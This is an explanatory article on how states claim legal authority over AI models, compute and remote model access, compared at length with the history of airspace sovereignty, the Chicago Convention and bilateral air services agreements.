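# National Control or Free Operation: Sovereignty Claims over AI Compute and Model Access

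## What does it mean for a state to claim sovereignty over an AI model?

AI sovereignty is a state's claim to decide which AI systems operate on its territory or serve the people there. Governments also use the term for the ability to run AI without depending on other countries. Both uses have spread quickly. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026, compiled by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

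A state's claim to sovereignty over an AI model is hard to place in law because a company can build the model in one country, run it in a second and serve customers in a third, and each government may then assert authority over it. Aircraft raised a similar difficulty in the twentieth century. States recognised each other's full sovereignty over the airspace above their territory, then traded rights to cross it. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) describes aviation as the most common comparison in discussions of governing AI, but thinks the rules for very large banks after the 2008 financial crisis are a closer match.

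### Weights, compute and remote access

The AI models at issue are large files of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network, a program whose many simple units pass signals to one another in layers. Developers find the weights by training the network on huge quantities of text, images and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

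Running a finished model, called inference, is a separate step from training it. Someone loads the weights onto chips, sends in a question and gets back an answer. Training and inference both need compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), but they can happen in different places. A developer can train a model in Texas, copy the weights to a data centre in Singapore and answer queries from there. Copying the weights costs very little compared with producing them, which is why governments care who holds a copy.

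Customers of the leading commercial models use them remotely, sending queries over a network to the provider's machines and receiving answers but not the weights. The provider can record the queries, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run it. The developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove the built-in safeguards more easily. Even when a model is available only remotely, some of its capability can cross a border through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one.

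### Supplier, host and user states

In relation to a model, a state can be a supplier state, a host state or a user state. The supplier state's law applies to the developer or to the chips the model runs on. The host state is where the data centre is located. The user state is the one whose residents, firms or agencies use the model. One country can be all three, as the United States is when an American firm in Ohio queries an American model hosted in Virginia.

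Host, supplier and user states have different grounds of jurisdiction, the links that entitle a state to regulate something. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the grounds that matter for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its soil, as well as conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A host state therefore relies on territory and a supplier state mainly on nationality. A user state has territorial authority over its own people and firms, but to regulate a foreign provider it has to argue that the provider's conduct has substantial effects on its territory.

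Several governments can hold valid claims over the same machine. International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A state's rules may cover conduct abroad, but its police and inspectors may not act in another country without that country's consent. Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim of jurisdiction gives a state control only if the state has enforcement power, the company cooperates or the governments involved reach an agreement.

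### Authority, capacity and the meanings of "sovereign"

A government that calls for AI sovereignty may want the legal right to make decisions or the practical ability to carry them out. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) explains this difference using political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1999 book *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*, which divided sovereignty into parts that a state can hold separately. Ottoman rulers in the nineteenth century, for example, had full legal title to their territory while foreign creditors ran their customs revenue.

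*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies all four of Krasner's kinds of sovereignty to AI. Westphalian sovereignty means excluding outside powers from authority within a territory. Domestic sovereignty is how public authority is organised within the state and its ability to exercise effective control. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, which Huynh extends to data, compute and capital. International legal sovereignty is, roughly, recognition by other states.

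A policy can strengthen one of these while weakening another. Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba, so it has an alternative if Washington or Beijing threatens to cut it off. But this exposes data on Malaysian soil to American and Chinese laws that apply to the providers even abroad. India's recent experience is an example of authority without control. Rules of February 2026 require large platforms to run automated tools that catch unlawful material, but in July the BBC reported that Instagram had carried paid advertisements leading users to such material. Staff shortages can have the same result. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

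The law is unsettled when the intruder is another state. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a country's networks violates its sovereignty, which would include a foreign intelligence service copying a national model. Kurosaki explains that most Western states look for physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. Stealing a model's weights causes none of these, since the victim's system keeps working normally. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a standalone rule in cyberspace, so British lawyers might have no rule to cite against such a theft.

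Kurosaki defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems, including their data, compute and weights, without foreign dependence or manipulation. Hardly any country could meet this definition. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, finds choke points at every layer, from minerals and energy through chips and networks to models and talent, and recommends that countries manage their dependence instead of trying to end it. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "harder" definitions, which require an entirely domestic supply chain, and "softer" ones, which require only some strategic control over foreign suppliers. Most countries cannot achieve the harder version, while the softer one is affordable but may give a false sense of security because the vendors keep their leverage.

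Stauffacher separates the claims by what the state wants to control. Infrastructure sovereignty concerns data centres and cloud services. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day) at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content. Stauffacher regards the infrastructure claim as largely compatible with international coordination. But competition over capability can make a country less willing to accept outside safety constraints, and divergent national rules are the most direct cause of fragmentation. A state with no advanced chips and no model of its own can still press a regulatory claim, and most states will be in that position.

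"Compute sovereignty" has at least three meanings. Stanford HAI notes that it can refer to legal authority over a data centre's location, the nationality of the data centre's owner or the nationality of its chip supplier. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) treats these as three levels and examines nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises the result: a handful of cloud providers build AI computing in a few regions, and almost all of it runs on one company's chips.

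A country can therefore have sovereignty in the first sense but not in the other two. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. The estimate is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment stands in for computing capacity, and 36% of the value has no identified operator. Still, when a government pays for a data centre at home, the operator is quite often also subject to US authority.

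### A bank in Jakarta

Suppose that staff at an Indonesian bank use an American company's model to summarise loan files. The company runs the model in Singapore, on chips designed by another American firm and made in Taiwan. The bank can only access the model remotely. Indonesian bankers worry about such arrangements. *Risiko Kebocoran Data Jadi Tantangan Utama Adopsi AI di Perbankan* (Disa, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of them rated data privacy as a main risk of AI.

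Indonesia is the user state, and its strongest control is over the bank. Under a regulation of the Financial Services Authority, OJK (2022), a bank must keep its electronic systems in data centres in Indonesia and may place one abroad only with OJK's permission. Rules that keep data or systems inside a country are called data localisation. Permission is available for six kinds of system, including those for the bank's internal management and for risk management shared with a foreign head office. In its published answers to banks' questions, OJK applies the same rule to cloud services outside Indonesia and adds that a core banking system, which keeps the accounts, must stay in the country. A tool for summarising loan files might qualify as internal management, but a chatbot that advises Indonesian customers would be less likely to. A bank might also argue that sending text to somebody else's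 model does not place its own system abroad, but OJK's answer on cloud services makes that argument risky.

If the bank breaks the rule, OJK can reprimand it in writing, then ban new products, freeze some of its business or lower its governance score. OJK has no such power over the American company, so it requires the bank's contract with the company to cover audit results, the reporting of critical incidents and access for OJK's inspectors. An application to place a system abroad must also include a letter from the provider's own supervisor stating that it does not object to an OJK inspection. Without that letter, Indonesia could not enforce its claim to inspect a system in Singapore.

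Singapore is the host state. Under the territorial principle, it could order the operator to preserve records, hand them over or disconnect the machines, and it could enforce these orders directly because the building, power supply and staff are in Singapore. It could not make the company stay, because the weights are a file and the company could load them in another country and keep serving the bank from there, subject to a new application to OJK.

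The United States is the supplier state, and its orders have the widest reach. Huynh points to the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to disclose data in their control wherever it is stored, so an American court could demand the bank's queries if the company keeps them. Washington could also try to make the company cut off foreign customers, the power at issue in its June 2026 order against the developer Anthropic. It could do this without access to Singapore, because the company's managers and money are in the United States and its engineers can switch off the service from there. Export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons, may also give Washington some control through the chips. They covered the weights of advanced models too until the government rescinded that rule in May 2025.

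Taiwan has the least power on the day the bank sends its query. It can regulate the factory and stop chips from leaving, which would greatly affect the next data centre, but its officers cannot reach chips already running in Singapore.

The orders can also conflict. OJK requires the bank to show, through its contract with the provider, that the provider will disclose bank secrets only as Indonesian law allows. If an American court demands the same records, the company must break either the contract or the order, and it has far more to lose at home. OJK would again direct its response at the bank, which must report a breach of secrecy within three working days of learning of it and decide whether to drop the provider. Indonesia, Singapore and the United States can each end the service, but none can guarantee that it continues. The lack of a guarantee may matter more than legal title to a bank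 that depends on the model, and it explains why governments with ample regulatory powers still spend money on capacity.

### Two presumptions

How a state should use its authority is still an open question. It can start from control and allow a foreign model to operate only with prior permission, or start from freedom and let the model operate until the state shows a reason to stop it.

The Indonesian regulation combines national control with free operation. Under Article 35, a bank must get OJK's approval before it places a system abroad, and OJK has up to three months to decide once the file is complete. Article 32 lets a bank choose its own technology provider, but OJK may order it to drop that provider if the arrangement makes supervision difficult or seems likely to. The newer implementing rules, in force since 1 March 2026, keep both approaches. RegAlert's *Regulation of the Board of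 Commissioners of the Financial Services Authority* (2026) lists permission for systems abroad among their subjects, and *Indonesia’s Financial Services Authority Strengthens the Digital Backbone of Banking Sector* (2026), by the law firm SSEK, explains that banks may hire foreign providers as long as OJK can still supervise and examine.

A supplier state faces the same choice when it decides whether its companies need a licence before they serve foreigners. In either case, the presumption determines who has to produce the evidence and who bears the burden of delay. The typical mistake under a permission rule is a useful service that never starts, which hardly anyone notices, while under a freedom rule it is a harm that the regulator discovers late. How much that lateness matters depends on the form of access. A provider can end remote access soon after an order arrives, so a state that waits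 for a reason can still act on it. If the developer has already published the weights, an order to the developer comes too late.

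## How did states gain sovereignty over their airspace?

At the start of the twentieth century, lawyers disputed the same two presumptions for balloons and airships that crossed borders. A state now has sovereignty over its airspace, meaning that it decides who may fly above its land and coastal waters and on what terms. Few people question this, but in 1906 a leading society of international lawyers voted for the opposite principle.

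The dispute goes back to the siege of Paris in 1870–71, when French balloons crossed the German lines and Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, threatened to treat the people in them as spies. The French jurist Joseph Ortolan objected that they were more like sailors running a blockade, and that a blockade was legally binding only if someone was there to enforce it. Johann Bluntschli, who defended the German position, accepted some freedom of flight at great heights but claimed control of the air within range of guns on the ground. Both men assumed that a state's authority over the air depended on what it could do there.

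### Fauchille's free air

Paul Fauchille, the French editor of a journal of international law, made the fullest case for freedom of the air in a 1901 article. A year later he submitted a draft code to the Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law), a private society of jurists whose resolutions do not bind governments. *Air Freedom* (Joseph English, 1931) reprints the draft's seventh article, under which the air is free and states have only the rights over it that they need to preserve themselves. Fauchille listed these as the rights to prevent espionage, enforce customs and health rules, and defend themselves.

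Fauchille reasoned that people can own only what they can seize and continuously occupy, and that the same condition applies to sovereignty. Critics replied that a state could dominate the sky with guns and lookouts. Fauchille answered that these could protect existing sovereignty but not create it. He followed Hugo Grotius, the Dutch lawyer who had argued three centuries earlier that no nation could own the open sea, because nobody can enclose it and ships do not use it up. Fauchille also worried that a sovereign state could close its air to travellers whenever it liked.

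Fauchille's exception for self-preservation was broad. A state could ban flight below a certain height except for take-off and landing. He first set the limit at 1,500 metres, because of photography from the air, and later cut it to 500 metres while proposing to ban aerial photography without permission. A state could also close the air around its fortresses and keep out foreign military craft. Harold Hazeltine, who lectured on air law in London in 1910, complained that these exceptions took back the freedom Fauchille had granted, since most flying would happen in the low zone that states controlled. Hazeltine's complaint was fair about how much freedom was left, but under Fauchille's rule a state that stopped a flight still had to show that its safety required it.

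### Westlake's reply

John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, answered Fauchille at the Institute's meeting in Ghent in 1906. He argued that the dispute was about the space above a state's land, which stays where it is, rather than the air, which blows from Belgium into France or Holland and which nobody can possess. This weakened the analogy between airspace and things that cannot be seized. Jenny Lycklama à Nijeholt, a Dutch jurist, developed the point in 1910, arguing that whoever rules within a certain sphere is sovereign there, with or without boundary marks.

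Westlake and Fauchille both accepted that a state had a right to protect itself and that foreigners had a right of innocent passage, which means crossing without doing harm. They disagreed about which right was the rule and which was the exception. Westlake thought the more precise right should be the rule, and he found protection much more precise than passage. The Institute had already made protection the rule for the strip of sea along a coast. Westlake added that a ship becomes less dangerous to the coast as it sails away, while an object dropped from a balloon hits harder the higher the balloon is, so a state's interest had no upper limit.

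The claim about precision is not very convincing, because "what a state needs for its protection" is about as vague as "harmless". Westlake gave a better reason in the discussion of coastal waters in his treatise on international law. No list of rights can cover every future case, and when a new one arises, the party with the general title has the main say in how it is decided. He thought that party should be the state whose safety was at stake. Flight was so new that most of the important cases were still to come.

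The Institute sided with Fauchille. *The International Law of Aerial Space*, an article of 1912, records a vote of 14 to 9.

The Institut de Droit International's resolution *Régime de la télégraphie sans fil* (1906) begins by declaring the air free, but the rest is about radio. It allows any state to block radio waves passing above its territory, at whatever height, as far as its security requires, but the state must then notify other governments at once. No article sets rules for flight, and Louis Blériot did not fly across the Channel until three years later. The vote shows what most of the jurists present thought in principle, but it is little evidence of what they would have accepted for aircraft.

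Opinion was less settled by the time aircraft were crossing borders regularly. In Madrid in 1911, the Institut de Droit International adopted *Le régime juridique des aérostats*, which required every aircraft to have one nationality, and again voted for free passage subject to security measures. Two years later the International Law Association, a rival body, also met in Madrid and took Westlake's side. It held that every state may prohibit or regulate flights above it, and that states ought to grant passage freely but were not obliged to.

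### The Paris conference of 1910

By then, governments had tried to write a treaty. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, nineteen European states met in Paris from 18 May to 29 June 1910 at France's invitation. Lyall, a historian of air law, writes that they nearly agreed on routes, airworthiness, registration and crew competence, but could not agree on the admission of foreign aircraft.

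A sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on military policy, gave the British account in a secret report of February 1913. Britain held that a state's sovereignty over its soil extends to the air above it, while the German delegates and some others held that the air is free to all. Britain had also told the conference in advance that no rule should limit a state's right to set the conditions for flight above its territory. The sub-committee conceded that the talks had technically failed over details of the rules for admitting foreign aircraft, but it blamed the disagreement over the principle of sovereignty.

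Those details mattered more than the sub-committee acknowledged. The provisional scheme would have required each state to admit the others' aircraft and to apply any restrictions equally to its own. A government could accept that duty by treaty without believing that the air was free, just as it can open a port to foreign ships without giving up sovereignty over it. Britain wanted to keep the power to treat foreigners differently. The sub-committee was also arguing for new legislation, so it had a reason to present the quarrel as one of principle. The Spectator's *The Laws of the Air* (1910) gives a simpler explanation, that two or three governments were frightened by the size of the problems.

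Military interests help explain the sides countries took. Germany had the best long-range airships and stood to gain from open skies, while Britain had relied on the sea for its defence. In June 1912 a Zeppelin flew uninvited over Dutch fortifications at about 300 feet. British officers thought spying from the air was easy, but they could not yet measure the danger from bombs.

Britain legislated without waiting for another conference. An Act of 1911 let ministers close areas to protect the public, after aeroplanes had flown over the crowds at the University Boat Race, and an Act of 1913 extended the power to national defence. The sub-committee wanted aircraft from abroad to enter through fixed gaps in the coastline and land at once. It also asked for power to fire on pilots who ignored signals, and the Committee of Imperial Defence cited as precedent an 1876 customs law that allowed officers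 to fire on smugglers' ships. The officials hoped that British legislation would encourage smaller countries, which were under pressure to accept freedom of the air, to do the same. A history of air law by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt traces national air decrees from 1910 to 1914.

### War and the treaty of 1919

When war broke out in 1914, neutral states closed their airspace to the armed forces of both sides. They sometimes enforced the ban with gunfire. In February 1916 Dutch sentries fired on the German airship L 19, which later came down in the North Sea. The French jurist Rolland wrote in the same year that the closures had become a custom, since states practised them, scholars supported them and almost everyone found them natural. But in 1919 the British air lawyer James Spaight described the custom only as a rule that air frontiers close in wartime, which does not settle who controls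 airspace in peacetime.

The victorious powers settled the question of airspace sovereignty at the Paris Peace Conference. In Article 1 of the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919), the parties recognised that "every Power" has "complete and exclusive" sovereignty over the air above its territory. By writing "recognise" and "every Power", they treated sovereignty as something all states already had, whether or not they joined the treaty. Lyall notes that the drafters took over most of the other provisions from 1910, so the war changed the opening principle much more than the technical rules.

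In Article 2, each party promised the other parties' aircraft innocent passage in peacetime, as long as they kept to the treaty's conditions. This looks like Westlake's arrangement of rule and exception, but his right of passage would have belonged to general international law. The American lawyer Clement Bouvé, whom English quotes, explained that the custom that formed during the war contained no right of passage, so states could create one only by agreement. A country outside the treaty had sovereignty over its airspace but no promise of passage for its aircraft.

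The treaty limited even its members' access to one another's airspace. Military aircraft needed special authorisation, and a state could close areas for military reasons or public safety and reserve domestic traffic for its own airlines. Under the original Article 5, members could admit aircraft from non-member countries only by special and temporary authorisation. This affected the United States, which, as Lyall explains, did not join because the treaty was associated with the League of Nations.

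Regular airlines were the hardest case. Article 15 let an aircraft cross another member's territory without landing, but required the consent of the states below for "international airways". Lawyers disagreed over whether this covered only marked routes or also the airlines that used them. *Freedom of Passage for International Air Services* (Slotemaker, 1932) devotes a chapter to the question. In June 1929 the treaty's commission approved an amendment that let each state require prior authorisation for any regular international service, with or without a landing. Within ten years, the promise of passage applied mainly to occasional flyers.

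Legal scholars accepted state control of the air after governments did. A year after Fauchille died, the Institut de Droit International's *La navigation aérienne internationale* (1927) began from the principle that each state regulates the use of the air above its territory. The members asked states to consider international traffic as well as their own security, and to apply their rules regardless of nationality.

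### Chicago, 1944

More than fifty governments sent delegates to Chicago in November 1944 to write the rules for postwar civil aviation. The Soviet Union did not attend. By then no major delegation disputed that states had sovereignty over their airspace, and the delegates argued about whose airlines would carry the passengers.

The United States was about to end the war with a large fleet of transport aircraft and the crews to fly them, while British factories had concentrated on fighters and bombers. The American delegation, under Adolf Berle, wanted governments to exchange rights broadly and let airlines decide how many flights to offer. Under its plan, an international body would handle technical standards but only advise on economic matters. Lord Swinton's British delegation wanted an international authority with the power to allot routes, divide capacity between countries and control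 fares. The British feared American airlines would otherwise take most of the traffic before other countries had the aircraft to compete. The Americans thought this authority would protect inefficient airlines and hold back growth.

Canada proposed a compromise in which an international authority would license services and set their initial frequency, but an airline could add flights if its aircraft were full enough. This would give weaker countries a share at the start and let popular airlines grow afterwards. American, British and Canadian negotiators narrowed their differences over several weeks but could not agree on how the increases should work, especially for passengers an airline carried from one foreign country to another.

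The delegates therefore signed a convention that covered sovereignty, safety and technical cooperation and left commercial rights almost entirely to separate agreements. Britain had wanted an international body with the power to allot routes, but the delegates created ICAO without that power.

### What the Chicago Convention lets a state control

Article 1 of the Chicago Convention repeats the 1919 principle that every state, not only the parties, has sovereignty over its airspace. Under Article 2, a state's territory consists of its land and the territorial waters next to it. Truxal (2019) points out in *Airspace sovereignty in the Chicago Regime* that ships have a right of innocent passage through those waters, but aircraft have no such right above them.

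Article 3 limits the Chicago Convention to civil aircraft. Aircraft used in military, customs or police services count as state aircraft, which may not fly over another country without its authorisation. Classification depends on use, so a government-owned airliner in ordinary commercial service is still civil.

For civil aircraft, the rules depend on whether the flight is part of a scheduled service. Under Article 5, an aircraft on a non-scheduled flight, such as a private plane, may cross another member state's territory or stop there to refuel without asking in advance. That state may order it to land and, over remote regions, may require it to follow a set route or get permission. This is the main remnant of the old right of passage. That right is much weaker for charter flights that pick up or set down paying passengers, because the state where they do so may impose any conditions it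 considers desirable.

Under Article 6, however, no airline may run a scheduled service over or into a member's territory without that state's special permission, even if the aircraft never lands. The state does not have to give a reason for refusing. Governments have since exchanged these permissions mostly through bilateral agreements.

Article 7 lets a state refuse foreign airlines permission for cabotage, which means carrying passengers or goods for pay between two points inside its territory. For example, a French airline flying from Paris to Los Angeles via New York has no right to sell tickets for only the New York to Los Angeles leg. A state that does open its domestic market promises not to specifically grant exclusive access to one country or its airlines.

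Article 9 lets a state close areas of its airspace for military necessity or public safety. The areas must be reasonable in size and location, and the state must not favour its own scheduled international airlines over foreign ones. In an emergency it may close its whole airspace immediately, provided that it treats the aircraft of all other countries alike. Fauchille similarly wanted any state that stopped a flight to have a reason and to treat countries equally. But Article 9 protects scheduled airlines only after they have obtained the permission that Article 6 requires.

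### Argument, war or enforcement

States began claiming sovereignty over their airspace before the First World War. Britain insisted on it in 1910 and had legislated for it by 1913, other countries had issued their own decrees, and the International Law Association endorsed the principle a year before the war. Many writers still trace airspace sovereignty to the war. *Reimagining State Sovereignty in International Aviation Law* (Sharma, 2025), for example, finds its roots in post-war anxiety about territorial security. Given the earlier dates, the war can only be part of the explanation. It turned scattered national rules into a practice that neutrals and belligerents shared, and it let the victors write the treaty without Germany, the chief opponent of the British position in 1910.

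Argument alone had less influence. Fauchille won the main vote among scholars, and governments ignored it. The 1919 treaty reflects Westlake's reasoning by making sovereignty the rule and passage the exception, but ministries already wanted that result for reasons of defence.

States probably gained sovereignty over their airspace mostly because they could enforce it. The American lawyer Arthur Kuhn pointed out in 1910 that the open sea is free because no state can control it, whereas a state can impose its will on the air above its territory. Aircraft have to land somewhere, and they fly within reach of the people below. Partial control was enough. The British sub-committee admitted that foreign aircraft could spy on Britain and get home unpunished, so it asked for the power to shoot at them.

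Satellites provide a rough test of whether sovereignty depended on the power to enforce it. Neither Westlake's argument nor the sovereignty that many jurists claimed had an upper limit. In October 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik passed over many countries without permission, and no government could stop it. States then accepted free passage in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out national claims to outer space. Sovereignty stopped at about the height where states could no longer enforce it, though their inability to do so was not the only reason, because the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to keep their own satellites overhead.

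Governments tightened the rule for scheduled airlines in peacetime, in 1929, and kept it in 1944 largely because they wanted to protect their own airlines and have something to trade for access abroad. Fears of spying and bombing don't explain such a strict rule, because neither threat required a state to turn away a passenger service that had registered its aircraft and followed a fixed route.

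## How do airlines get permission to cross borders, and what has freer access brought?

Under the Chicago Convention, an airline needs special permission for every scheduled service into another country, so governments have traded permissions since 1944. They sort these permissions into nine "freedoms of the air", each a right that one state grants to another for its airlines.

### The nine freedoms

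Singapore Airlines' route from Singapore to New York by way of Frankfurt illustrates the first five freedoms as ICAO's *Freedoms of the Air* defines them. The first freedom is the right to fly across a country without landing, which the airline needs from India and other states along the way. The second is the right to land for purposes other than picking up or dropping off traffic, and the airline would need only that from Germany if it stopped in Frankfurt just to refuel. The third freedom lets it carry passengers from Singapore to Frankfurt, and the fourth lets it carry passengers from Frankfurt to Singapore. The fifth covers passengers who board in Frankfurt and get off in New York, and the airline needs permission from both Germany and the United States to carry them.

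ICAO describes the remaining four as "so-called" freedoms because states have recognised only the first five by international treaty. An airline uses the sixth when it carries passengers between two foreign countries through its home airport, for example from Sydney to London with a change of plane in Singapore. Governments find this hard to police, since each half of the journey is an ordinary flight to or from the airline's home. The seventh would let Singapore Airlines fly between Frankfurt and New York without stopping in Singapore. The eighth and ninth concern cabotage, which is carriage within a foreign country, either as a leg of an international service (the eighth) or on a service that operates entirely inside that country (the ninth).

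### Two treaties from 1944

Besides the main convention, the delegates at Chicago wrote two optional treaties for states that wanted to exchange freedoms with many countries at once. The International Air Services Transit Agreement covers overflight and stops for fuel or repairs, while the International Air Transport Agreement covers all five of the original freedoms. ICAO's *International Air Services Transit Agreement* lists 135 states as parties to the first treaty, and its *International Air Transport Agreement* lists 11 as parties to the second.

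Governments gave up little by allowing overflight. A government that lets a foreign airliner pass overhead loses no passengers to it, can still set the route and charge for the facilities it uses, and gains the same right for its own airlines over every other member's territory.

Countries were more reluctant to grant the fifth freedom because it let foreign airlines compete for passengers between other countries. The United States wanted it for its long routes. The American Historical Association gave the example of a flight from New York to Calcutta, on which the airline could not refill the seats of passengers who got off along the way without the fifth freedom. Before the war, long routes had often needed heavy subsidies. Countries along the way saw the added competition as a threat. In *Hodgson to Evatt*, a 1944 cable home, the Australian diplomat Hodgson complained that American airlines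 would compete openly on the route across the Tasman Sea and onward to England, with no corresponding benefit to Australia. Greece and Turkey joined the five-freedom treaty with reservations about the fifth freedom.

The United States gave notice in July 1946 that it was leaving the International Air Transport Agreement. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Chicago Air Agreement* (1946), the State Department said the treaty could not be relied on to establish routes for American airlines and that Washington would negotiate with countries individually. Seven of the eighteen states that accepted the treaty later withdrew, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Air Transport Agreement*. Thirty governments tried again in Geneva in November 1947 but, as Truxal recounts, could not agree on capacity and the fifth freedom.

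Even the transit treaty has large gaps. Russia, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have not joined, and China applies it only to Hong Kong and Macao. Canada left in 1988, and Brazil joined only in 2022. A country with a lot of territory under busy routes may gain more from selling overflight rights than from joining. Before 2022, European airlines paid the Russian carrier Aeroflot hundreds of millions of dollars a year to cross Siberia.

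### What an air services agreement contains

While the five-freedom treaty was failing, Britain and the United States met in Bermuda in January 1946 and reached an air services agreement within four weeks. Such an agreement is a treaty in which states exchange freedoms and attach conditions. Broadly, the Americans accepted government control of fares and the British gave up fixed quotas of flights. That September, both governments recommended the Bermuda principles for agreements with other countries (U.S. State Department, *Circular telegram*, 1946). Other governments copied the Bermuda agreement's clauses for decades, and its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Final Act of the Civil Aviation Conference* (1946), is a good guide to what such treaties contain.

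An agreement lists the routes that airlines may fly. Bermuda's annex named the places that each country's airlines could serve and let them carry some fifth-freedom passengers between points on the way. Later agreements could be much more restrictive. *Estimating the Gains from Liberalizing Services Trade* (Cristea, Hummels and Roberson, 2017) gives the example of the 1980 treaty between the United States and China, which let airlines connect four American cities with Shanghai and Beijing and permitted stops in only one third-country city, Tokyo.

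The capacity clause governs how many seats or flights an airline may offer. In the strictest version, governments fix the number before the service starts. The Bermuda agreement let airlines set capacity initially, but they had to base it mainly on traffic between their own country and the final destination, and the governments would consult regularly about whether they did. In the most liberal version, airlines decide. *Free Sky and Clouds of Restrictions* (Piermartini and Rousová, 2009) counted clauses in agreements covering about 2,300 pairs of countries in 2005. Governments fixed capacity in advance for 1,324 pairs, used the Bermuda method for 327 and left airlines free for 464.

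Gulf News' *India, UAE open skies agreement is key to lowering airfares* reports that the limits on weekly seats between India and the emirates of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, 66,000 and 50,000 respectively, have not changed since 2014–15. The article draws on a report that the Emirati embassy helped release, and Emirati airlines have lobbied for more seats for a decade.

The Bermuda agreement let airlines set fares together at conferences of their trade association, IATA, subject to approval by both governments. Airlines had to file a new fare at least thirty days ahead. In Piermartini and Rousová's count, 1,625 of the pairs still required both governments' approval. Under the more liberal "dual disapproval", a fare stands unless both governments object, so neither can protect its own airline by blocking a rival's cheap ticket.

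Each government then designates the airlines that may use the rights. At Bermuda, each side promised to give the other's designated airlines operating permission without undue delay if they met the normal legal requirements and the ownership clause. Some agreements allow only one airline from each country, usually the national carrier.

Under the ownership-and-control clause, a government may refuse or revoke permission if it is not satisfied that nationals hold "substantial ownership and effective control" of the airline. The Bermuda text accepted nationals of either country, but most agreements require nationals of the country that designated the airline. If investors from Dubai bought most of a Dutch airline, Washington could stop it from using Dutch rights to fly to the United States, because otherwise the investors would gain access for which their own government had given nothing in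 return. The clause also protects national airlines from foreign takeover, since a buyer risks losing the routes that made the airline worth buying.

Under the safety clauses, each country recognises the other's certificates for aircraft and crew, so an airline does not need to have its aircraft certified again in every country it serves. The visiting airline must still obey local rules on entry, navigation, customs and immigration.

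Either country can end the agreement. The Bermuda text required twelve months' notice, and disputes that the two governments could not settle went to ICAO's predecessor for a non-binding report.

### From Bermuda II to the European market

Britain used the termination clause in June 1976 because its ministers thought American airlines were taking too much of the traffic. Negotiators agreed on a replacement just as the notice ran out a year later. The new treaty, Bermuda II, tightened control of capacity over the North Atlantic, cut back American fifth-freedom rights, and allowed only one airline from each country on most routes. Until 2008, no more than two airlines from each country could fly between London's Heathrow airport and the United States.

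The United States deregulated its domestic airlines in 1978 and wanted foreign governments to do the same on international routes. In 1992 it signed its first open skies agreement, with the Netherlands. The Dutch had a small home market and an airline, KLM, that depended on passengers changing planes in Amsterdam, so they had much more to gain than to lose. The agreement also put pressure on larger neighbours, since German travellers could now reach America through Amsterdam. Germany signed its own agreement in 1996. *More Flexible International Travel* (Button, 2014) describes the American strategy as dealing with one country at a time. From 1992 to 2013 the United States signed 106 such agreements.

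According to the US International Trade Administration (2007), an open skies agreement removes limits on the number of airlines and flights, the routes and the type of aircraft, and lets airlines fly on to third countries. Safety and security rules still apply. The states keep their sovereignty but change the default between themselves, so that an airline that meets the conditions may fly unless a government has grounds under the agreement to stop it.

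European Union members went further, letting their airlines fly between member states and set their own fares from 1993, and fly domestic routes in one another's countries from 1997. The Irish airline Ryanair can therefore carry passengers from Italy to Spain, or between two Italian cities, without stopping in Ireland. For these flights, the EU replaced the national ownership requirement with a European one, so an Irish airline may have mainly German or French shareholders.

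This conflicted with the members' treaties with outside countries, which still required airlines to have national owners. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice held that such clauses discriminated against other European airlines. *Air Service Agreements, Connectivity and Emissions* (Fontagné, Mitaritonna and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments have since amended about 900 agreements to recognise any EU airline with an establishment in the member state concerned.

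The 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States applied from March 2008. It let any EU airline fly to the United States from any EU city and ended the limit on which airlines could fly between Heathrow and the United States. American airlines gained the right to carry passengers between EU countries on flights that started in the United States, while US domestic routes stayed closed to European airlines. The United States kept its 25% cap on foreign ownership of voting shares in American airlines.

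Ownership has been the hardest restriction to remove. Havel and Sanchez (2011), in *Restoring Global Aviation's "Cosmopolitan Mentalité"*, argue that because of it no genuinely international airline exists. Companies work around the restriction through their corporate structure. IAG, a holding company based in Spain, owns British Airways and Iberia but keeps them as separate airlines with aircraft registered in Britain and Spain, as Truxal describes. Under looser ownership clauses, an airline might register wherever the rules are easiest, a risk that the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, compares to shipping's "flags of convenience". When Norwegian Air Shuttle, an airline from outside the EU, set up an Irish subsidiary for long-haul flights, American unions and airlines objected that it would undercut labour standards. The US government took about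 three years to approve it, until December 2016.

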